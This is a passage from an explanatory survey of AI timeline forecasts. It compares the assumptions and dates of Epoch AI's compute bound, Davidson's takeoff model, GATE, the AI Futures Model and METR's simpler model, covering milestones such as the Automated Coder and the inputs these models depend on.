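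Like Cotra's method, this one gives an upper bound on the compute that TAI needs, and so a latest date for its arrival. The probability that TAI arrives by each year is therefore a minimum, and a forecaster who treats the median as a best guess will expect TAI too late.

In July 2023, Epoch AI started reducing the requirement to get a central estimate. The model multiplies each value's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so 10³² becomes 10³⁰ and 10³⁹ becomes 10³⁵. The fraction reflects a judgement that the bound is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as the leading AI systems still work by predicting text.

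After this adjustment, the median of 2029 is not a latest date for TAI. It is also not a date for indistinguishable text, which needs the unadjusted compute and, on the same trends, that would be available later. Anyone comparing the model with a survey question about AI-written papers would have to undo the adjustment first.

### Objections to the judge and the papers

Nuño Sempere reviewed the report for Epoch AI and liked it. In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere described the report's result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, and thought Barnett and Besiroglu should have made this more obvious. The main condition is that the scaling law continues to hold. The law has so many adjustable constants that it might fit past data too closely, though Sempere had no strong view on whether it does.

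Sempere found the slowdown factor irritating because people who knew they updated their odds 53 times too slowly could just update 53 times faster. Barnett and Besiroglu answer this well by also describing a judge who notices only a fraction of the evidence. Noticing one clue in 53 produces the same average delay, and knowing about the problem doesn't reveal the missed clues. Sempere suspected that people also misread some clues, taking signs of a machine for signs of a human. A constant factor can't represent that error.

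The calculation also assumes that language is ergodic, which means roughly that a long enough sample shows the statistical patterns of the whole. Sempere wondered whether this is true of texts that contain new scientific discoveries, which are the texts Epoch AI cares about, but considered the assumption a respectable approximation.

Rare, obvious mistakes look like a bigger problem than Sempere expected. A model might write exactly like a human except that once in every 1,000 tokens it produces something no human would write. Developers measure loss on human text, where these mistakes never occur, so the mistakes add only about 0.001 nats per token to the measured loss. By the formula, an ideal judge would need 2,300 tokens to identify the machine, and a human judge about 122,000. But anyone can spot an obvious mistake, so the human judge would identify it after about 1,000. For a model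 like this, the calculation underestimates the compute required, so it doesn't give the upper bound it was supposed to.

Another objection is that a paper is only the last stage of research. This matters little in mathematics, because a reader can check the proof on the page. But a biology paper only reports an experiment, and a model trained on such papers might learn to invent plausible results. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge to be as strong as necessary, with tools and unlimited time. A judge who repeated the experiments would expose invented results, so an AI could satisfy that judge only by getting the science right.

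This reply works, but it makes the target much harder to reach. A slowdown of 53 describes a judge who reads the paper and misses most of the clues. A judge who catches everything has a slowdown of 1, which raises the compute requirement by about eleven orders of magnitude. The 2029 date depends on the lenient judge, but the argument that indistinguishable papers require real scientific ability depends on the strict one. Intermediate judges are possible, but nobody has shown that any would be both strict enough to rule out fabrication and lenient enough for the early date.

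Another weakness is that the scaling law comes from models DeepMind trained on general internet data. In Epoch AI's 2023 essay, Barnett replies that the exponents are similar for many kinds of data, even though the other constants differ. He suggests allowing for the greater difficulty of scientific writing by adding, for example, two orders of magnitude to the requirement.

An AI can also fail the test by writing better than humans. A judge will identify it immediately if its proofs are unusually short or its papers cite every relevant result in twelve languages. Developers have little reason to add human failings to an AI that already does the work, so TAI might arrive without any AI ever passing the test. The date when an AI passes is still an upper bound on when TAI arrives, but it is less useful for estimating the actual date.

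Barnett and Besiroglu hope experiments will settle some of these questions. They propose applying the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and comparing the predicted compute with the compute programs needed to play at human level. A large overestimate would show how loose the bound is, though the method's success on board games would be weak evidence about research.

### Barnett's own estimate

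In the same essay, Barnett says that less than about 10³⁵ FLOP, with 2022 algorithms, would probably be enough for text longer than a scientific paper to pass as human. His personal estimate of the compute needed for TAI is lower than this bound. It centres on 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude.

The numbers differ a thousandfold mainly because the larger is an upper bound and the smaller, 10³², is Barnett's best guess. He expects developers to find a method that needs less compute than imitating people almost perfectly. His number also refers to a different event. It is the size of the largest training run in the year before world output jumps by 30% or one of his other two conditions is met, whatever kind of AI is responsible.

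Barnett's median date of 2045 is nevertheless later than the 2036 that the interactive model gave at the time. The model estimates when enough compute will be available. Barnett estimates when AI will have its effect on the world, and he allows for delays such as war and slow progress in robotics.

He illustrates the wait with 2023 hardware. The world's AI chips could together perform at most about 10²² FLOP per second. Even with software as efficient as the brain, they could run only about 10 million human-equivalent workers, compared with a human workforce of around three billion. More chips would require more factories, and a typical one takes about three years to build.

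Barnett also said the interactive model's dates might be too late, because the model extends past trends in spending, chips and algorithms but leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up those trends before it can do everything a human can.

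## Growth models: when AI could do all cognitive tasks

Long before AI can do everything a person can, it may be good enough to speed up the research that produces better AI. Davidson's 2023 model includes this feedback and measures AI's progress by the share of the world's cognitive tasks it could do. Davidson was mainly interested in takeoff, which he defined as the time from 20% of tasks to 100%, but the model also gives a date for reaching 100%.

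### What AI has to be able to do

Davidson calls this endpoint AGI, meaning one or more AI systems that can readily perform almost every cognitive task as well as a human professional. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, he weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. If people earned 0.1% of the world's pay by proofreading, AI's ability to proofread counts for 0.1% of the total, however hard proofreading was to automate.

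"Readily" means that employers could profitably switch to the AI within a year. An AI that could read X-rays only after a hospital spent three years reorganising its records would not count.

An AI that can do a task automates it only if enough copies can run to replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, one copy that writes good emails isn't enough. This requirement changes Davidson's dates by less than a year, because he expects that by the time developers can train AGI, the world will have enough compute to run about 10 trillion copies.

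None of this requires anyone to use the AI. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that AI will go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years. He expects the share of tasks that AI is used for to take about ten years to rise from 20% to more than 95%, provided the AI does what its developers intend. Computers and the internet took decades to affect economic growth noticeably, and workers who stand to lose their jobs will resist. People may also hesitate to let AI run a government, even if they have good reason to trust it. He isn't confident about the ten years, since superhuman AI might find ways around these obstacles.

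Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains "can automate" as "theoretically smart enough to automate". This condition is weaker than Davidson's because it leaves out the profit requirement and the one-year limit. The post also refers to jobs instead of tasks, which changes what 20% means, because AI could do a fifth of the tasks in every job without being able to take over any whole job.

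### From a fifth of the tasks to all of them

Davidson's best guess is that AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms, and that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times less, or 10³² FLOP. He admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, might be enough for 5%, and AI able to do 50% might already be transforming the economy. AI able to do 20% could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output, which was then about $100 trillion.

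The factor of 10,000 is a compromise between higher and lower estimates. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's. Davidson guesses that it might take two more improvements of that size to get from 20% to 100%, or about five orders of magnitude more compute. Brain size suggests a smaller gap. A brain that is 10% larger is associated with about five extra IQ points, so a brain ten times as large would, on a very speculative extrapolation, add about 120. An AI model ten times as large needs about 100 times as much training compute, or two orders of magnitude.

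Brain comparisons treat intelligence as a single scale, though, and AI may be much better suited to some tasks than to others. If AI can learn the easiest fifth of tasks from feedback that arrives within seconds, but needs months per example for the hardest, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude. Davidson considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

For the percentages in between, the model interpolates on a logarithmic scale. With his best-guess inputs, the interpolation gives these figures:

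| Effective compute of the largest training run (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Share of cognitive tasks AI can perform |
|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 0% |
| 10³¹ | 9% |
| 10³² | 20% |
| 10³³ | 38% |
| 10³⁴ | 56% |
| 10³⁵ | 78% |
| 10³⁶ | 100% |

Once AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds roughly another fifth of the total. If effective compute grew by a steady half an order of magnitude a year, AI would take four years to go from 20% to 56%, and another four to reach 100%.

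### How partial automation speeds up progress

Davidson assumes that investors recognize AI's economic value once it can do about 6% of tasks, which takes about 5×10³⁰ FLOP in his best-guess case. From then on, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a limit, and growth in chip research investment rises from about 4% to 17% a year.

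AI also does some of the research itself. Suppose it takes over half the tasks involved in designing chips. The human researchers can all move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people and progress at least doubles. If AI does far more work on its own half than people used to do, progress speeds up further, but the human half holds it back. When AI does a share x of the tasks, Davidson puts the immediate speed-up between

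1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³

This is 1.25 to 2 times for a fifth of the tasks, 2 to 8 times for half, and 4 to 64 times for three quarters. The exponent of 3 comes from his guess about how strongly the unautomated tasks limit output. He applies the same reasoning to the whole economy.

With Davidson's best-guess inputs, AI would take about 12 years to go from doing 20% of tasks to 100% through human investment alone, and about five years with AI's help. He finds almost the same ratio in a toy model, where the speed of progress is 1/x and x is the fraction of the way still to go. The last 80% of the way would take 0.8 units of time at a constant speed of 1, but takes 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units with the acceleration, which is 2.5 times as fast.

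Because of this feedback, AGI can arrive earlier when takeoff is slower. If AI still needs 10³⁶ FLOP to do 100% of cognitive tasks but the gap widens, it needs less compute to do the first 20%, so it starts helping with research sooner.

In the model, developers can also make up for a smaller training run by running the AI for longer on each task. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the AI model 30 times larger. Davidson thinks such methods could reduce the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, possibly more. Including them makes his best-guess date about five years earlier.

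### Which run gives which date

Writers quote several dates from Davidson's model. All of them are for AI that could do all cognitive tasks, but they come from different runs.

| Date for 100% | Years from 20% to 100% | Run |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | Not given with this date | Single run with Davidson's chosen settings |
| 2043 | 2.9 | Median of the report's 10,000 simulations |
| 2044 | 5 | Single run with the report's best-guess inputs |
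| 2045 | 3.6 | Median of a different set of simulations |
| 2034 | 1.7 | Median of simulations with a much lower compute requirement, centred on 10³¹ FLOP |

The 2043 figure is the report's main result and appears on the model's website in *Monte Carlo analysis*. The model gives a 10% chance that AI can do all cognitive tasks by 2029 or 2030, and an 11% chance that it still can't by 2100. The 2045 figure comes from another page on the site, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*.

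AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives 2040 as the original prediction of Davidson's model with his own settings, but Davidson's report gives 2044 for its best-guess run. The most likely explanation is that the 2040 run lets AI make up for less training with extra thinking time, since this moves the best-guess date about five years earlier.

The three to four years that people quote for takeoff are the medians of 2.9 and 3.6 years. These are shorter than the gap between the median dates for 20% and 100%, which is five years in the 2043 run (2038.3 to 2043.3). Davidson's program calculates the length of takeoff in each simulation and then takes the median, leaving out simulations that don't reach 100% by 2100. A minority of very long takeoffs raises the average to 5.1 years but hardly affects the median.

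Davidson's own median for takeoff is also three years, and his range is wider than the model's. He puts more probability on a takeoff of under a year, because AI might improve in a sudden jump, but he also expects delays the model ignores, such as the time needed to gather data.

### One compute requirement under two labels

Davidson based his compute requirement on Cotra's distribution for transformative AI (TAI), which she had derived from brains and evolution, rather than calculating it from the tasks themselves. According to the notes to the report on Open Philanthropy's website, he made only two changes. He assumed that doing all cognitive tasks, "a higher bar" than TAI, takes ten times as much compute, and he reduced the chance that even the evolution anchor is too low from 10% to 4%.

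The published median for AI that can do all cognitive tasks is 2043, nine years before Cotra's median of 2052 for TAI, even though the first target is harder and should come later. The order comes from the forecasts' different growth assumptions, so the two dates don't form a single timeline. Comparing best-guess runs, Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to early AI's help with research and production, and about two to faster growth in spending on training.

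The change of target has the opposite effect, of about two years. Davidson's best-guess date moves from 2038 to 2044 to 2050 as the requirement for all cognitive tasks rises from 10³³ to 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP, so each factor of ten adds about two years. For the middle case, he compares his 2044 with 2050 for TAI in Cotra's model. His own model would have put TAI at about 2042, making the gap between the models eight years instead of six, so the different targets hide some of the disagreement.

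Two years before AI can do all cognitive tasks, world output in Davidson's simulations has a median doubling time of 2.4 years, just under the two and a half years in Cotra's definition of TAI. By that definition, TAI comes about two years before AI can do all the tasks. But the model assumes that people put AI to work as soon as it is ready, so Davidson considers its growth rates too high. If adoption takes ten years, growth might not reach Cotra's threshold until well after AI can do all the tasks.

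### GATE: all tasks, but no robots

Epoch AI took a similar approach in *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. GATE calculates how fast investment will grow, whereas Davidson assumes a rate. In the model, an imaginary planner divides each year's world output between consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximize people's long-run benefit from consumption. If automation is expected to bring large gains, the planner invests heavily before AI has earned much.

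Full automation in GATE means AI that can perform essentially all tasks in the economy. The model does not separate manual from cognitive tasks, so an electrician's wiring counts as well as a lawyer's advice, but it does not include robots. When Epoch AI announced GATE, it acknowledged that AI in the model can replace human labour in every task without a body, whereas real AI would probably need extra equipment. GATE's date for full automation therefore makes more sense as a date for automating cognitive tasks, because the machines needed for manual tasks would still have to be built.

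GATE's compute requirement is 10^36.5, or about 3×10³⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI took this number from Cotra's estimates for transformative AI, without mentioning any adjustment for GATE's harder target. The base year also changed, since Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms and GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms. According to the GATE paper, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given task roughly every year, so five years of progress reduce it by a factor of about 30. In Davidson's units, GATE's requirement would be about 10³⁸ FLOP, a hundred times his own.

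GATE starts with 10% of tasks automated. With the default settings, this share begins to rise when effective compute reaches about 10^30.5 FLOP, and each further tenfold increase adds 15 percentage points until the share reaches 100% at 10^36.5. As in Davidson's model, extra computation on a task can replace some of the training. By default, AI can use up to 100,000 times the usual computation on a task, which makes up for a training run about 300 times too small. With that much extra computation, AI could do every task after a training run of 10^34 FLOP.

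AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median parameters give AGI in 2034, nine years before Davidson's median, even though GATE's compute requirement is higher. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5×10²⁵ FLOP, so reaching 10³⁴ by 2034 would require effective compute to grow roughly eightfold every year.

The planner's spending helps explain such growth. With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into developing AI. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic. Davidson's model, by contrast, limits spending on the largest training run to about 1% of world output.

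Epoch AI does not present 2034 as its own forecast. Its guide to the model says that the results depend on the chosen assumptions, and recommends using the results to study the general course of automation. The *Epoch impact report 2025* adds that the model needs calibrating with real-world data before it can give realistic predictions. The announcement claims more loosely that, even under conservative assumptions, the world could have enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

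### Problems with counting tasks

Both models measure progress against a fixed list of tasks, but people keep inventing new tasks. In a companion post, Davidson suggests that technology may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people worked in farming, without coming close to automating the rest. AI might likewise automate 20% of the tasks of 2020 by fairly simple methods over several decades, while people move on to other work. *GATE* notes that some commentators expect new tasks to make full automation impossible.

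The objection gets weaker as the share of existing tasks the AI can do approaches 100%. An AI that can do everything a professional did in 2020, including learning an unfamiliar job, could probably learn most new jobs too, while one that can do only 20% of the old tasks might be useless for the new ones. Adding future tasks to the requirement is a weaker reply, because which tasks those are depends on when the AI arrives, and the forecaster would have to guess that date to calculate it.

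Tasks also differ in ways a single difficulty scale can't show. AI has an advantage where training data is plentiful, answers are easy to check and mistakes do little harm. A task that people find easy may have none of these features. Epoch AI left these differences out of GATE partly because nobody has good measurements of what physical tasks are worth or of how robots would do them. A forecaster can easily replace GATE's automation formula, but would need data for a better one.

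The single scale in Davidson's model can produce strange results. If a forecaster raises the requirement for the hardest tasks from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP but still thinks that 10³² is enough for 20% of tasks, the interpolation lowers the requirement for 5% from about 4×10³⁰ to 3×10²⁹ FLOP. Investors in the model then increase their spending on AI sooner, even though the forecaster has learnt nothing new about easy tasks. The shape of this curve affects the date for 100% less than it affects the dates of earlier milestones, but it still matters because early automation speeds up later progress.

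The tasks within a job are also hard to separate, and companies usually need years to reorganise work so that a machine can do part of it. Davidson counts AI as readily able to do a task only if companies could make that change within a year. AI that can readily do 20% of tasks may therefore have to be nearly as capable as AI that can do them all, which Davidson gives as a reason for a smaller gap between the two.

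In both models, automating a high percentage of tasks need not have a large effect on the economy, because the remaining tasks can limit total output. In an example from *GATE*, unlimited labour on a third of all tasks multiplies total output by only 2.25. Davidson also includes machines and buildings, which cognitive work cannot replace. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would raise world output about sixfold. The strength of these bottlenecks is among the least certain inputs in either model, so the percentages are a better guide to what AI can do than to how fast the economy will grow.

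Even the current percentage is uncertain. In 2023 Davidson estimated that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, because automating 1% would add about $500 billion to world output and the AI market was worth at most $100 billion a year. GATE starts at 10% in 2025. Epoch AI inferred that figure partly from world spending on computer chips by the 2000s and partly from a study of automation between 1987 and 2017. Most of the difference is probably due to definitions, since GATE's 10% includes work that was automated with ordinary computers and machines long before modern AI.

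## Benchmark and productivity trends: when AI takes over coding and AI research

The team behind the AI 2027 scenario starts from how well existing AI systems write software. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that by 2025, trends in test scores had become better evidence than comparisons with the brain for how much compute advanced AI needs.

The team chose coding because automating it might lead to the automation of AI research. Once that happens, Lifland told AXRP, AI's abilities might improve very quickly. He therefore forecasts when AI will take over coding, then when it will take over the rest of AI research, and then when it will be able to do everything else. Each milestone has its own test.

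### The Superhuman Coder

Lifland and Jurkovic published their forecast of the Superhuman Coder (SC) alongside the scenario in April 2025. The productivity test for an SC requires 30 agents for every engineer on the staff, each 30 times as fast as the best engineer, which together are equivalent to 900 copies of the best engineer. Speed is measured by how long a task takes, so an agent that writes no faster than a person but makes far fewer false starts could qualify. The SC must also handle coding in every researcher's speciality. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first SC to choose experiments at least as well as the median researcher at a leading company, but did not require it.

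Their simpler method extends a trend that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had just reported. METR measures an AI's time horizon. If an AI succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled human 15 minutes, its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had that time horizon in March 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.5 months.

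Lifland's median estimate of the horizon an SC needs was 10 years, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. At 2,000 working hours a year, Lifland's figure is 80,000 times the starting point, or a little over 16 doublings, which would take about six years. Jurkovic's is 1,000 times the starting point, or ten doublings, which would take less than four years.

Both published medians were nevertheless 2027. One reason is that each forecaster put a probability of 40% or 45% on doublings getting easier, so that every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes about four, and even an infinite number would take only 45 months in total. Under this assumption, AI reaches Jurkovic's horizon after about 29 months and Lifland's after 37. Their model also accounts for AI speeding up its own development along the way, and adjusts for cost, speed and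 companies' unreleased models.

The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks such as making a program run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated past scores and found that AI would match the best humans on five of these tasks some time in 2026. Such an AI would still fall well short of an SC, so they estimated how long each missing ability would take to develop at the 2024 pace of progress. These are Lifland's medians:

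| What the AI must also be able to do | Months |
|---|---|
| Complete software projects that take a human about a month | 18 |
| Work in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 |
| Work from a vague description, without tests to check the result | 6 |
| Handle several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 |
| Do the particular work of a leading AI company | 1.7 |
| Run as 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 |
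| Anything overlooked | 5.5 |

The medians add up to 42.5 months, before any speed-up from AI's own help. Nearly seven of those months are for cost and speed, so a forecaster whose target was an AI that matched the best engineer in coding skill, cost and speed would leave them out. This method gave a median of 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. After allowing for things that neither method covers, Lifland settled on 2030 and Jurkovic on 2028.

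### From the Automated Coder to superintelligence

In December 2025 the team replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model, which has a longer series of milestones. Each test is defined as if the AI arrived in the present day, so the standard stays fixed while companies and jobs change.

| Milestone | Test in the AI Futures Model |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Working alone on 5% of a leading AI company's compute, it gets as much coding done as the company's human coders would without any AI |
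| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Its research taste equals that of a company with only human researchers, each as skilled as the best one |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | With the same resources and preparation, it could do those jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

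Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

The AC test compares AI alone with humans alone. A company would rather fire its engineers than give up its AI once the AI alone could finish more features than the engineers alone, however many they finish together. Suppose each would finish about 100 features a month alone, and together they finish 300. The company has reached AC, but it would still lose two thirds of its output by firing the engineers, so it has a strong reason to keep them.

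*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also describes an AC as "replacing the project's entire coding staff", which makes the milestone sound harder to reach than it is. By the exact definition, an AC has to match the engineers a company actually has. This is far easier than the test for SC, which requires matching 900 copies of the company's best engineer for every engineer it employs.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains SAR as a similar choice. A company has reached it, roughly, when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. As with an AC, humans might still add something, but the AI has to beat that team rather than just match the company's current staff.

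An AI company with an AC can write the code for any experiment, but it still has limited compute to run experiments. Better research taste gets more out of that compute. By default, the AI Futures Model assumes that a researcher in the top 0.1% gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and the AI replaces the humans it has overtaken. How soon SAR follows AC depends mostly on how good the AI's taste is when AC arrives, how fast it improves, and how much the shortage of compute for experiments slows research.

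After SAR, research might speed up without any more compute, because an AI with better research taste can build a successor with better taste still. But new ideas also get harder to find. In 38% of simulations with Lifland's settings, taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, and each doubling of research speed comes sooner than the last. In the rest, the company needs more compute to keep speeding up its research.

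The general milestones are less well supported. The model calculates how good AI is at AI research and then converts this into ability at other jobs, a step that its creators call very rough. The TED-AI test also fits its name poorly, since an AI could take over most remote jobs by matching the people who do them now rather than top experts. The test requires only enough compute to do any 10% of the jobs at once, whereas Davidson's target requires enough copies of the AI to replace everyone.

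### Time horizons and the compute for an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model originally used time horizons only to set the effective compute that AC requires. Brendan Halstead, who helped build the model, wrote in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that other methods, such as Cotra's brain comparisons, could be used to estimate this requirement instead.

The calculation first relates past AI systems' time horizons to their effective compute. Extending this relationship to the time horizon that an AC supposedly needs gives the effective compute required. The rest of the model estimates when a company will have that much. Lifland prefers this to extending the time-horizon trend by date because investment and research staff cannot keep growing at current rates, while automated research could speed up progress.

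The result depends heavily on whether later doublings of the time horizon take less effective compute than earlier ones. Lifland gave this a 45% chance in the 2025 forecast but gives it 90% in the new model, because he expects AI eventually to beat humans at tasks of every length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, and a trend that doubles at a steady rate never reaches infinity. He also thinks an AI able to do a 100-year task needs few new skills for a 500-year task, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many.

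When Lifland made this argument on the podcast AXRP, its host, Daniel Filan, replied that METR takes its human times only from people who succeeded. If one person in 10,000 can do a kind of task, and takes an hour, METR counts it as a one-hour task. An AI that completes 30% of such tasks is far better at them than people are, yet its 50% time horizon is below an hour. Whether the horizon becomes infinite when AI overtakes humans therefore depends on how METR treats human failures. Lifland agreed that the definition has odd consequences. He would rather time a typical worker and assume they eventually finish.

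METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, reports that changing this assumption could move the AC date from 2028 to 2049. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, found a smaller effect with his own settings, under which assuming steady doublings delayed AC by five years, to 2034.

The team also hasn't agreed on the time horizon that would mark AC. In December 2025 Lifland used about 125 years and Kokotajlo used three years. One reader called both figures "complete overkill", and Kokotajlo agreed about the 125-year figure. Going from one year to 125 takes seven doublings, which would take more than two years at four months per doubling.

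A time horizon depends on which tasks are used and whose completion times are measured. For the Superhuman Coder, Lifland thought a six-month horizon would be enough if the tasks were real company work and the times came from the best people, working with strong incentives. If the horizon was extrapolated from METR's own tasks and timings, he thought it would need to be 10 years. It is also unclear what counts as a three-year task, because a human engineer on a three-year project talks to a manager throughout, and nobody has specified how much of that help the AI would get. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to AC. For example, an AI might complete well-specified tasks of any length and still be poor at finding out what its colleagues want.

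AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, and that his AC median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement would account for about six of those eighteen months. That part of the shift came from a new opinion about which test result corresponds to the target, which stayed the same. Most of the rest presumably comes from his estimate of the doubling time, which he lowered from 5.5 months to four.

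The trend is also getting harder to measure. METR has to pay people to do the tasks, which costs more as the tasks get longer. By the time of Lifland's interview, the latest 50% time horizon was about 14 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the team added two other ways of setting the compute for AC, and it trusts coding uplift the most. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the part due to AI is the uplift minus 1. If that part doubles at a steady rate, the time until AC is

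months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1)/(uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 in August 2026 and at 20 when AC arrives. The part due to AI is the uplift minus 1, and he put its doubling time at five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so AC arrives around May 2028.

All three inputs are partly guesses. For today's uplift, Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because a METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low, since people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. At the high end, Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April 2026.

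The doubling time comes mostly from the same employees, whose answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part due to AI, which is the amount above 1, grew twelvefold from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lengthens the doubling time to three and a half months because the latest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but a constant exaggeration would affect the growth rate much less than the level. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both expected slower growth.

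Changing one input at a time, and leaving the others at Kokotajlo's values, gives these dates:

| Change | Arrival of AC |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | End of April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift at AC is 32 | September 2028 |

The last row uses the median uplift at AC in the full AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo prefers 20 because the full model leaves out the possibility of using AI for coding tasks it does less efficiently than humans. Choosing between 20 and 32 changes the date by less than four months, which is why the team prefers uplift to time horizons. People still disagree about the present uplift, but a good study could settle that, whereas none can settle whether AC needs a time horizon of one year or 125 years.

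The twentyfold speed-up is for engineers who work with AI. An AI working without them only has to match what they would do without AI, which is an uplift of 1. Much of the twentyfold gain could therefore disappear if the company actually fired its engineers when AC arrived.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that people can report their own uplift. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, the company would rather fire 98% of them than give up its best models, and suspects that the researchers would reject that conclusion. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about this kind of trade-off, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into an uplift of only about 1.3, which understates AI's total uplift because GPT-5.2 was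 already some help. OpenAI's question is close to the definition of AC. If it asked about software engineers and compared the newest AI with no AI, AC would be the point at which the answer reaches 100%.

The third method uses revenue. The team estimates how the leading AI company's annual revenue rises as its models become more capable, and guesses what that revenue will be when AC arrives. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers, and no specific revenue figure corresponds to AC.

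With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods give similar dates, which he found surprising and somewhat reassuring. He chose the inputs before seeing the results. The agreement is still weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters would be, because one person with one general view of AI progress chose all the inputs. The team also admits it may have leaned towards its existing views without noticing.

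### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 adjustable inputs. Thomas Kwa of METR thought this made it hard to understand and wrote a version with eight. His version drops time horizons and treats coding and research taste as a single skill. Its median date for the automation of 99% of AI research and development is around 2032.

The model has two main equations:

rate of software progress = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

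f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, S is the efficiency of the software and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. As in Davidson's model, the human researchers all move to the remaining tasks. The exponents α and ζ describe how much labour and compute help, and β describes how quickly further improvements get harder. In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The automated share reaches one half when effective compute, C × S, equals E, and v determines how fast the share rises.

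Kwa assumed that AI had automated between a quarter and a half of the work by January 2026. With his range for v, raising that share from 50% to 99% takes between 1,000 and about 200 million times as much effective compute. The share never reaches 100%, so the target is different from AC and SAR. If a company in this model fired every human, L would be zero and progress would stop, even with 99.9% of the work automated. AI alone could never do as well as humans alone, so strictly speaking the model never reaches AC or SAR.

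Comparing the milestones by uplift gives a different order. Automating a share f of the work speeds up researchers by a factor of 1/(1 − f), so 99% automation makes them 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo expects an uplift of 20 at AC, which corresponds to 95% automation. An AC could therefore arrive some time before 99% automation, although the comparison is loose because AC covers only coding and METR's target covers all AI research.

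Kwa presents the result as a rough forecast of when AC or SAR will arrive, and says that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The model is meant to be conservative: it leaves humans some of the work, assumes AI has no superhuman research taste, and slows the growth of compute after 2029. Most simulations still produce between 300 and 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Given these assumptions, 2032 is a cautious date for very fast AI research, but it isn't a later estimate of the milestones in the AI Futures Model.

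### The dates in late 2026

The team's median dates for AC have moved as follows. Halstead's first forecast came in August.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | – | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | – | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

The August forecasts span wide ranges of dates. Kokotajlo gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland gave it a 90% chance by October 2070, and Halstead by January 2050.

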